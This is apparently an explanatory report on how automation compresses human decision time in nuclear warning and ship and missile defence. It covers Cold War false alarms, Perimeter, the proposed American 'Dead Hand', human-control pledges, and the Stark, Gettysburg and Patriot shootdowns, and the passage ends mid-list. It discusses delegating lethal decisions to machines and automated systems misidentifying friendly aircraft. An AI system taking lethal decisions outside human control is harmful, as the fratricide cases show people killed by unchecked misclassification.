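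The next serious alarm came at about 2:30 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD had no sign of an attack, displays differed between command posts, and the numbers changed in no sensible pattern. The system constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip costing less than a dollar had been replacing some of the zeros with twos. The fault recurred three days later while engineers were trying to find it.

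Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair that during one of these alarms an officer woke him in the night with a call reporting 220 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call told him it was a false alarm. Blair dates this to 1979 but also attributes the alarm to a faulty chip. The chip and the time of the call both suggest that it happened in June 1980.

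On 26 September 1983, shortly after midnight, a Soviet warning satellite reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had a few minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts that he reported a malfunction. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which were new. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He had to make his report without ground radars, which could not have seen the missiles until well into their flight. The radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

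In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within several minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Some Russian specialists doubt that Yeltsin came near a decision, and he may have exaggerated the episode to look in command.

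### Would other checks have stopped a launch?

One can object that these alarms were never close to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for radar data. In the United States in 1979 and 1980, officers found the errors before anyone told the president. Blair, who wanted to show that the system was dangerous, agreed that even the really close calls of the Cold War did not reach the president. The warning system had several kinds of sensors so that officers could check one against another, and this is roughly what happened.

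The objection is fairly strong for an alarm on a quiet night but much weaker for one in a crisis, because an alarm is more likely to be real when an attack was already likely. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99% of real attacks and also, by mistake, on one night in 10,000 when there is no attack, and that a second, independent sensor is equally reliable. The chance that an attack is under way would be as follows (the figures are invented).

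| | Before the alarm | After the alarm | After the alarm, if the second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 0.01% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | about 99% | about 50% |

On the quiet night, an officer should assume the alarm is false even before checking. In the crisis, an officer who checked the second sensor and found nothing could still think there was an even chance that missiles were coming. None of the four alarms came during a confrontation like October 1962, although the 1983 alarm came in a tense year, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner.

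The checks also depend on the people doing them. By Brzezinski's account, his main worry was how to convince a sleepy president that the attack was real and required a response. He had the authority to wake the president but no way to test the warning himself. If the third call had come five minutes later, Carter would have had to decide too. He might well have asked whether the satellites and radars agreed, and the error might have come out then. Nuclear war was therefore not necessarily minutes away, but the system needed several minutes to correct itself, and a president would have had only about that long to decide.

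### Deciding beforehand

Another way to deal with a lack of time is pre-delegation, which gives a subordinate or a machine authority in advance to act if set conditions arise. President Eisenhower approved it for nuclear weapons in 1957. By the end of 1959, senior American commanders had written instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces came under attack and there was no time, or no way, to reach the president. This meant that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation.

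The risk of delegating authority in advance was that a commander might act on a local emergency without knowing what was happening elsewhere. McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy kept the arrangement anyway. Presidents up to Reagan pre-delegated authority extensively, according to Blair, and the government cut this back when the Cold War ended because it could weaken civilian control.

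The Soviet Union's partly automatic Perimeter system entered service in the mid-1980s. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in use. In most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and got no response from the General Staff, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. They could send up rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but apparently rejected it.

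Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leader died, and nothing would happen if the warning was false. Eisenhower's instructions could lead to a launch before anything had exploded in the United States. Perimeter required both explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the leadership, so the satellite report that Petrov received would not have triggered it.

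Yarynich's argument works only if leaders trust Perimeter to respond to a real attack and not to mistake an accident, or a single explosion combined with a communications failure, for an attack. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter an American attack.

### The case for an automated American response

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked on nuclear deterrence in American military education and research, proposed an American system of this kind in a War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave less time to respond. Hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre below the view of some radars, and stealthy cruise missiles might give little warning. If detecting and assessing an attack took all the available time, a president could not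 give an order, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to strike first.

They considered other responses, including making American forces better able to survive an attack and basing weapons closer to Russia and China so that those countries would also have less time to react. But they thought the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, following decisions the president had made beforehand. Unlike Perimeter as most accounts describe it, this system would do much of the judging and might have to act before any warhead landed.

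Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, responded the next month. He strongly supported military AI but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. One reason for doubt, according to Horowitz, is that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large collection of real ones. The system could fail when the real world differed from the simulation, or an enemy could deceive or hack it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, expects AI to help with planning and maintenance but wants to preserve human judgment in critical decisions.

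The main difficulty with the proposal is that nobody can test the system against a real attack, and one mistake may leave nobody alive to correct it. Better AI would not remove this difficulty, although AI has improved greatly since 2019 and a modern system would probably have spotted the random twos of June 1980.

The proposal also assumes that the United States must retaliate within minutes or lose the ability to do so. That is true of its silo-based missiles, but submarines at sea would survive. Lowther and McGiffin make a stronger point, that an enemy might kill the president and destroy the communications used to order submarines to fire. Protecting those communications and the line of succession would address that problem without leaving the decision to a machine during the attack.

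### Removing the need for haste

Blair recommended this approach. He wanted the United States to give up its silo missiles, stop planning to launch on warning, and rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for an order. He wanted to fund the protection of command and communications first, even if that meant buying fewer new missiles. Under his plan, the president would leave quickly for a command post that could survive an attack, and decide how to respond after learning who had attacked and with what.

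Schelling's argument about the fear of surprise attack supports this, since neither side gains much by striking first if enough of the other's weapons would survive. But supporters of the silo missiles say an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them. Without the silo missiles, the enemy could concentrate on a few submarine and bomber bases and try to track the submarines at sea. Under the plan, a president would also have to accept nuclear explosions on American soil before responding. Waiting would avoid starting a nuclear war over a false warning, but if the warning was real, the United States would lose weapons it could have used.

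A less drastic option is to keep the missiles in silos but not plan on launching them before an attack lands. An attack would destroy some of them, but the submarines could still retaliate. This is probably the simplest change, because it requires new plans and exercises but no new weapons.

Governments can also lower alert levels so that nobody can launch quickly. For example, they can store warheads away from missiles or remove parts that take hours to replace. American bombers already carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime. Crews would need 12 to 24 hours to load them, so a false alarm that lasted six minutes would be over long before the bombers were ready.

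The usual objection to lower alert levels is that they could make a crisis worse. If both sides need 24 hours to ready their missiles and one starts six hours earlier, for six hours only its missiles will be usable. Each government would then have a reason to start first, as the armies of 1914 did. It is also difficult to check that the other side has taken its missiles off alert. These problems matter less if each side keeps some submarines at sea, because the side that starts late can still retaliate. Lower alert levels therefore seem safest for countries that already have forces able to survive an attack.

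### When AI would lengthen or shorten the decision

AI could change how much time a president has to decide, even if it never controls a launch. Horowitz, a political scientist writing in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI's effect depends on time, uncertainty and confidence. Software that recognises an enemy launch faster can give the president more time. In the table above, cutting the assessment from three minutes to one would raise the time left in a submarine attack from six minutes to eight. Horowitz thinks this could allow slower, more careful thinking and make a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

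But AI may also speed up conventional fighting. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours, or its leaders in the first strike, may adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. AI could also help an enemy find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would weaken the forces that allow a government to wait before launching. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. An attacker would have to track many mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and would need a huge number of sensors to follow submarines across an ocean.

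Horowitz expects people's trust in the software to change in three stages. At first, people may trust a new system more than it deserves. This makes them likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. A future Petrov might see five missiles on the screen and assume that the software had already checked whether five was a strange number. After some failures, trust may fall below what an improved system deserves. Officers would then use the minutes the system saved to recheck its results, or ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. With more experience, trust should come to match performance.

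Nuclear warning crews may find it hard to reach this last stage. People learn how far to trust a navigation app by using it every day. Warning crews see many harmless launches but no nuclear attacks, so they can learn how often the software raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real attack. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust might even be useful here.

Horowitz expects governments that are confident their forces can survive a first strike to take fewer risks with AI. More vulnerable governments, such as North Korea's or perhaps Pakistan's, may find automation more tempting. He says there is not yet enough evidence to test these predictions, but they fit the Soviet case, since Moscow built Perimeter when it feared an attack on its leaders. They also suggest that the states with the most reason to automate have the least time to correct a mistake.

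### Pledges to keep people in charge

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, but none from Israel or North Korea.

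| State | Statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | People take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons stay under human control |
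| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and United Kingdom, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Supports human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |

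The promises differ in scope. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could follow it while relying on a warning that no person had checked. The American, British and French wording also covers "informing" the decision, which should keep people involved in assessing the warning. But even this wording sets no minimum time for human judgment, so a president who gets a 30-second briefing and six minutes to decide still counts as a human in the loop.

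SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that governments also have no shared understanding of "human in the loop" or "human control". Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promise. They point to the Soviet precedent and, like Horowitz, think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

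American and Chinese leaders returned to the subject in late 2026. After Xi visited the White House in September, the Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control", and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them, and considers them more useful for reducing suspicion.

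After President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons specifically. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

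At the same summit Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia agreed to a declaration that repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, calls that line a recycled vow and notes that the declaration names none of the wars being fought. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a more hopeful view of agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. But it finds that governments have yet to turn their statements into formal commitments, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The three powers now plan to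 discuss nuclear risk reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

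## Decisions in seconds: how automated defences engage a missile

A president with six minutes can still ask an adviser whether a warning is real. A warship's captain may have only 13 seconds to decide after a fast cruise missile comes over the horizon, and a tank crew under fire from a rocket launcher has less than one second. At these speeds, armed forces leave most of the work to computers. An engagement is the process from detecting one target to hitting it with one weapon. How much a person can contribute depends on which part of that process they still have time to influence.

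### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a destroyer's radar detects an echo from something small and low over the water. A single echo could come from a wave or a flock of birds, so the computer collects more echoes and joins them into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and course. People have little to do at this point, although they chose beforehand how the radar would search.

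The system then has to classify the object. The ship sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF), and the computer compares the object's speed, height and radar signals with those of known missiles and aircraft. Operators can often help most here, because they may have information the computer lacks, such as when a friendly jet is due back. For the US Army's Patriot system, Bertuccelli (2004) estimated in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* that identification takes 10 to 60 seconds, compared with about 20 for detecting the launch.

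If several objects are approaching, the computer ranks them, mainly by how soon each could hit. It then pairs each one with a weapon that can reach it in time. A long-range interceptor cannot turn onto a target a few hundred metres away, and a gun cannot hit one 20 kilometres off. An operator can change the order or the weapon.

Before the weapon fires, a human in the loop has to approve the shot, while one on the loop can only stop it. Operators can destroy some interceptors after launch, but the flight may last only a few seconds. The radar then checks whether the target has broken up. If it is still coming, the ship fires again or switches to a shorter-range weapon.

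### Four systems compared

Phalanx is a gun that many warships carry as a last defence. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire and assess the result by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, so it can shoot for about 21 seconds before reloading. In automatic mode it completes the whole sequence without an operator's approval. In manual mode it identifies a threat and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire the gun. The training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes an override that lets the operator break off an engagement.

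Aegis connects the radars, computers and missiles of American destroyers and cruisers. Crews can approve each shot or set it to fire automatically at objects that meet certain conditions. Supervisors can override the weapon it assigns to a target, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*.

Israel's Iron Dome protects towns and bases from rockets. It calculates where each rocket will land and saves interceptors by not firing at those heading for open ground. Trophy, another Israeli system, protects a single armoured vehicle. Its radar detects an incoming grenade or anti-tank missile, and a launcher on the vehicle fires a burst of metal pellets at it.

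| System | Main targets | Time to react | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles | Seconds to minutes | Approves each shot, or sets rules and can stop the system |
| Iron Dome | Rockets, shells and drones | About 15 to 90 seconds, depending on the distance | Usually approves the launch |
| Phalanx | Missiles, aircraft, drones and small boats that get past other defences | A few seconds | Fires in manual mode, or can stop the gun in automatic mode |
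| Trophy | Anti-tank rockets and missiles | A fraction of a second | Switches it on beforehand |

A grenade fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light coming on. A Trophy crew therefore decides beforehand, perhaps hours before the attack, whether to switch the system on. The crew can then consider whether its own soldiers will be walking beside the vehicle, where the pellets could hit them.

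### How long a ship has

A warship's main problem is the curve of the Earth, which hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. The distance at which radar can first see the missile is roughly:

radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from up to 27.6 kilometres away. Suppose the missile flies at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, and the ship wants to hit it at least 5 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point 26.6 seconds after it appears on radar. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second needs 5.6 seconds to get there, so the crew has to launch it within 21 seconds of the missile appearing. If tracking and identification take 8 seconds, 13 seconds remain for the decision.

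A slower missile, at 300 metres a second, leaves 62 seconds. The formula uses the square root of the radar's height, so doubling that height to 40 metres would add only nine seconds against the faster missile.

A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres adds far more, because its horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometres away. Such a small object is hard to pick out over water, so the table below assumes that the aircraft first detects the missile 100 kilometres from the ship.

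| Missile speed | First seen by | Distance from ship | Latest launch | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 m/s | Ship | 27.6 km | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 300 m/s | Ship | 27.6 km | 70 seconds | 62 seconds |
| 850 m/s | Aircraft | 100 km | 106 seconds | 98 seconds |
| 300 m/s | Aircraft | 100 km | 311 seconds | 303 seconds |

With an aircraft overhead, the captain could spend a minute and a half deciding how to respond to the fast missile, long enough to question the operators and check with another ship. This extra time depends on the aircraft being in the right place and the data link working.

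All of these figures assume that the first interceptor hits. If it misses at 5 kilometres, the fast missile arrives six seconds later. To see the result of one shot and still have time for another at 5 kilometres, a captain has to aim the first shot to intercept the missile farther out. If checking the result takes one second, the first interceptor must launch within about 8.3 seconds of the missile appearing. Identification takes 8 of those seconds, which leaves about a third of a second for the decision. Ships can avoid waiting for the first result by firing two interceptors at once, but they then run out of them sooner.

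### What officers in the Red Sea reported

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking shipping in the Red Sea in late 2023 and became the first force to use ballistic missiles against ships. These missiles come down from high altitude, so the horizon matters less, but they travel at about five times the speed of sound.

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith, the captain of USS *Mason*, said his crew could see the missiles one to two minutes before they arrived. On these figures, the captain has about 8% to 25% of the warning time to decide.

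Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS *Carney* gave a similar figure, nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish", though the officers were giving reporters rough figures and may not all have been timing the same steps. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that Robertson's crew used that time to ask whether the missile was coming towards them, whether their weapons could reach it, and whether anyone was on deck, where a launch could injure them. These questions are narrow enough for a trained crew to answer quickly, and they do not include why the Houthis fired or how the United States should respond.

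Crews sometimes got more warning than the radar gave them. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told *60 Minutes* that a surveillance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack, because the Houthis used it to find their target. Crews who had noticed this pattern could prepare before the Houthis launched a missile.

In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about six seconds.

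In June 2025, USS *Thomas Hudner* was helping to defend Israel when one of its missiles hit an attack drone less than a mile away. A second drone, following the first, was already too close for the ship's missiles. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) reports that the combat system assigned the second drone to the deck gun, whose third shot hit it a few hundred feet from the ship.

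### Why nobody negotiates during an engagement

Most anti-ship missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so even an enemy commander who accepted an offer at once could not stop the missile.

Shooting down the missile usually harms nobody, though the ship loses an interceptor and debris falls into the sea. If the crew waits and the missile is real, sailors may die. The case for automation is therefore much stronger than for a nuclear launch, where acting on a false alarm could kill millions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, but would exempt defences against incoming munitions.

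A successful defence can also give governments time to negotiate, because leaders are under less pressure to retaliate when their sailors have survived. But they may still retaliate. On 7 May 2026, Iranian forces attacked three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. The Americans intercepted the attack and then struck back in what CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, called self-defence.

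### When there may be people on board

If the object on the radar could be a crewed aircraft, operators have more reason to use any spare seconds to radio it before firing. Firing by mistake may kill the people on board, and a pilot can reply, turn away or explain a faulty transponder.

On 22 December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two American F/A-18 jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. The jets were returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* after a Houthi attack. The two aviators in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

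The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The IFF system was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. The link that shared aircraft positions between ships had also been failing, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, according to Air Force Times (2025), but no orders followed in the next few minutes.

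The captain decided to fire, and the investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him improve it. Requiring human approval did little good, because the captain relied on the same incorrect classification that an automatic system would have used. Working IFF equipment, or a watch team that knew the equipment had failed, would probably have helped more than a few extra seconds. The Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too and has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

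In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military threat and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). The year before, another American ship in the same waters had failed to engage a real threat.

### USS *Stark* and the cost of not firing

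On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS *Stark*, a frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship fired no weapons and launched no decoys. The investigation report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:58 p.m. | *Stark*'s radar detects the aircraft about 70 nautical miles away |
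| 9:03 | An operator asks to send a radio warning, and the officer in charge tells him to wait |
| 9:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 9:07 | The pilot fires the first missile, and the officer in charge notices the turn |
| 9:08 | The pilot fires the second missile, and *Stark* sends its first two radio calls |
| 9:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

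The crew had 11 minutes to respond after the first radar contact and about four after the aircraft turned. Iraqi aircraft often flew past American ships, Iraq was close to being an ally, and the officer in charge expected this one to fly past too. The captain was in his cabin and did not know his ship had the aircraft on radar. The sailor who operated Phalanx had gone to the toilet at about 8:50, and the gun stayed in standby throughout.

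The radio calls came too late. After 9:07 the pilot could not have called back the first missile, even if he had realised his mistake. An earlier call might have led him to turn away. Three days before, another Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. The destroyer's crew radioed when the aircraft was 39 miles away, turned the ship so that its weapons could engage the aircraft, and put a missile on the launcher. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, that pilot never turned towards the ship. He may never have intended to attack, but the crew was ready in case he did.

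The Naval Institute's account says Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic mode and *Stark* had also turned. The missiles came in near the edge of the area the gun could cover, and the gun was overdue for a test firing. The Navy's investigators were more confident about the ship's defences as a whole. *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports them as saying that the combat system could have defended the ship without its having to take the first hit.

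The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). This was sensible as long as someone was watching the aircraft and ready to use the gun, but on 17 May nobody was. A ship that keeps its defences in manual to protect passing aircraft needs an operator at the console and a clear point at which the crew will switch to automatic. The aircraft's turn at 9:05 would have been a reasonable point to switch.

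### Saturation attacks

An attacker can overwhelm a defence by sending more weapons at once than it can handle. Suppose the ship with 13 seconds to decide can launch one interceptor every two seconds. If it starts at once, it can fire seven, enough to stop seven missiles if every interceptor hits. If the captain thinks for six seconds first, the ship can fire only four. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile in case one misses, the six-second delay reduces the number of missiles it can engage from three to two.

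Deliberating about the first missile uses up the time needed for the others, so crews are under pressure to approve a whole group of targets together or let the system fire by itself. One wrong classification can then lead to several shots, as the second jet's crew found near *Gettysburg*.

Slow drones give the crew plenty of time to decide, but they can use up the ship's interceptors. A drone that appears 27.6 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, takes more than nine minutes to arrive. The ship carries a limited number of interceptors and usually has to return to port to reload. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* put the cost of a Standard missile at up to $4 million, against perhaps $10,000 for a Houthi drone. *Carney* faced 19 threats on a single day in October 2023, and its crew learned to use the deck gun on predictable targets.

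Iran has since tried larger mixed attacks. The Washington Examiner's *Two US destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz under Iranian missile barrage* (2026) reported that two destroyers passed through the strait on 4 May 2026 under fire from missiles, drones and fast boats, with helicopters and other aircraft helping to defend them. After the attack on 7 May, Iran's army said it had launched eight cruise missiles and 24 explosive drones and had hit its targets with one missile and three drones (Arab Times (2026)). The United States said nothing had struck the ships, and the next day it released pictures of all three operating in the Arabian Sea. The pictures make serious damage unlikely but don't rule out a minor hit.

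Another destroyer, USS *Spruance*, shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). These results suggest that modern warships can cope with attacks of this size. They are weaker evidence of how warships would cope with dozens of fast missiles timed to arrive together, an attack that a country such as China could probably attempt.

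### Golden Dome and the first three minutes

Golden Dome, the missile defence plan that President Trump announced in May 2025, would require decisions almost this fast about missiles that take half an hour to reach the United States. It includes interceptors in orbit, some of which would attack during the boost phase, while the missile's engine is still burning. A missile in this phase is bright and easy to track, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But an intercontinental missile's boost phase usually lasts only three to five minutes.

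Suppose the missile's engine burns for 180 seconds and satellites need 45 seconds to detect the missile and establish its course. The nearest interceptor is 500 kilometres away and flies at 4 kilometres a second, so it needs 125 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 10 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the engine burned for 240 seconds, there would be 70 seconds to decide.

The United States could gain time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one was always closer. Reducing the distance to 400 kilometres would raise the decision time from 10 seconds to 35, but it would take roughly 56% more interceptors because each would cover a smaller area. Defending against a saturation attack would be much more expensive. If an enemy launched ten missiles from one region at the same moment, ten interceptors would have to be within reach, and because interceptors in low orbit constantly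 circle the Earth, the whole fleet would have to be about ten times as large.

Ten seconds is not long enough to reach the president, so the authority to fire a boost-phase interceptor would almost certainly have to be delegated in advance to an officer or a computer. This is less dangerous than delegating a nuclear launch, because an interceptor fired by mistake does not destroy a city. But a rocket launched from Russia or China could be carrying a satellite or astronauts. Shooting it down would be an attack on another nuclear power, and the president might not hear about it until afterwards.

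## What a human supervisor can do in a few seconds

Armed forces usually keep a person at the controls of an automated air defence system to stop it when it makes a mistake. The US Army's Patriot crews had that job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

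### Patriot's two modes

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop and has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, supervising the system without having to approve each shot.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to identify. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence what the computer does next.

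The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to approve each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it later reduced crews' training and experience. He warned about this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. His account presents him as having been right, but the Army's own board of inquiry also criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment.

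### A Tornado classified as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A British Tornado, returning from a mission over Iraq, began its descent towards a nearby air base. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

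British investigators found that several safeguards had already failed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. American investigators blamed the misidentification on the IFF failure and found that the battery crew had followed the rules, according to American Forces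 Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The best estimate of how long the crew had is about one minute, from the British inquiry, whose investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and the witnesses' statements. Two other accounts give shorter times. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, which may be a single step within a longer engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the whole engagement, from detection to impact, at under ten seconds. That is hard to believe, because the Tornado was about 5.5 kilometres up and the interceptor's flight alone would have taken several seconds.

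It is also unclear which mode the battery was using. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), people believed both 2003 shootdowns happened in automatic mode, but the British inquiry describes a crew that decided to launch.

If the crew did have a minute, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The British investigators concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the crew were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have killed them while they waited.

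### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over central Iraq. Hawley gives this sequence:

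1. Radar interference created a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare.
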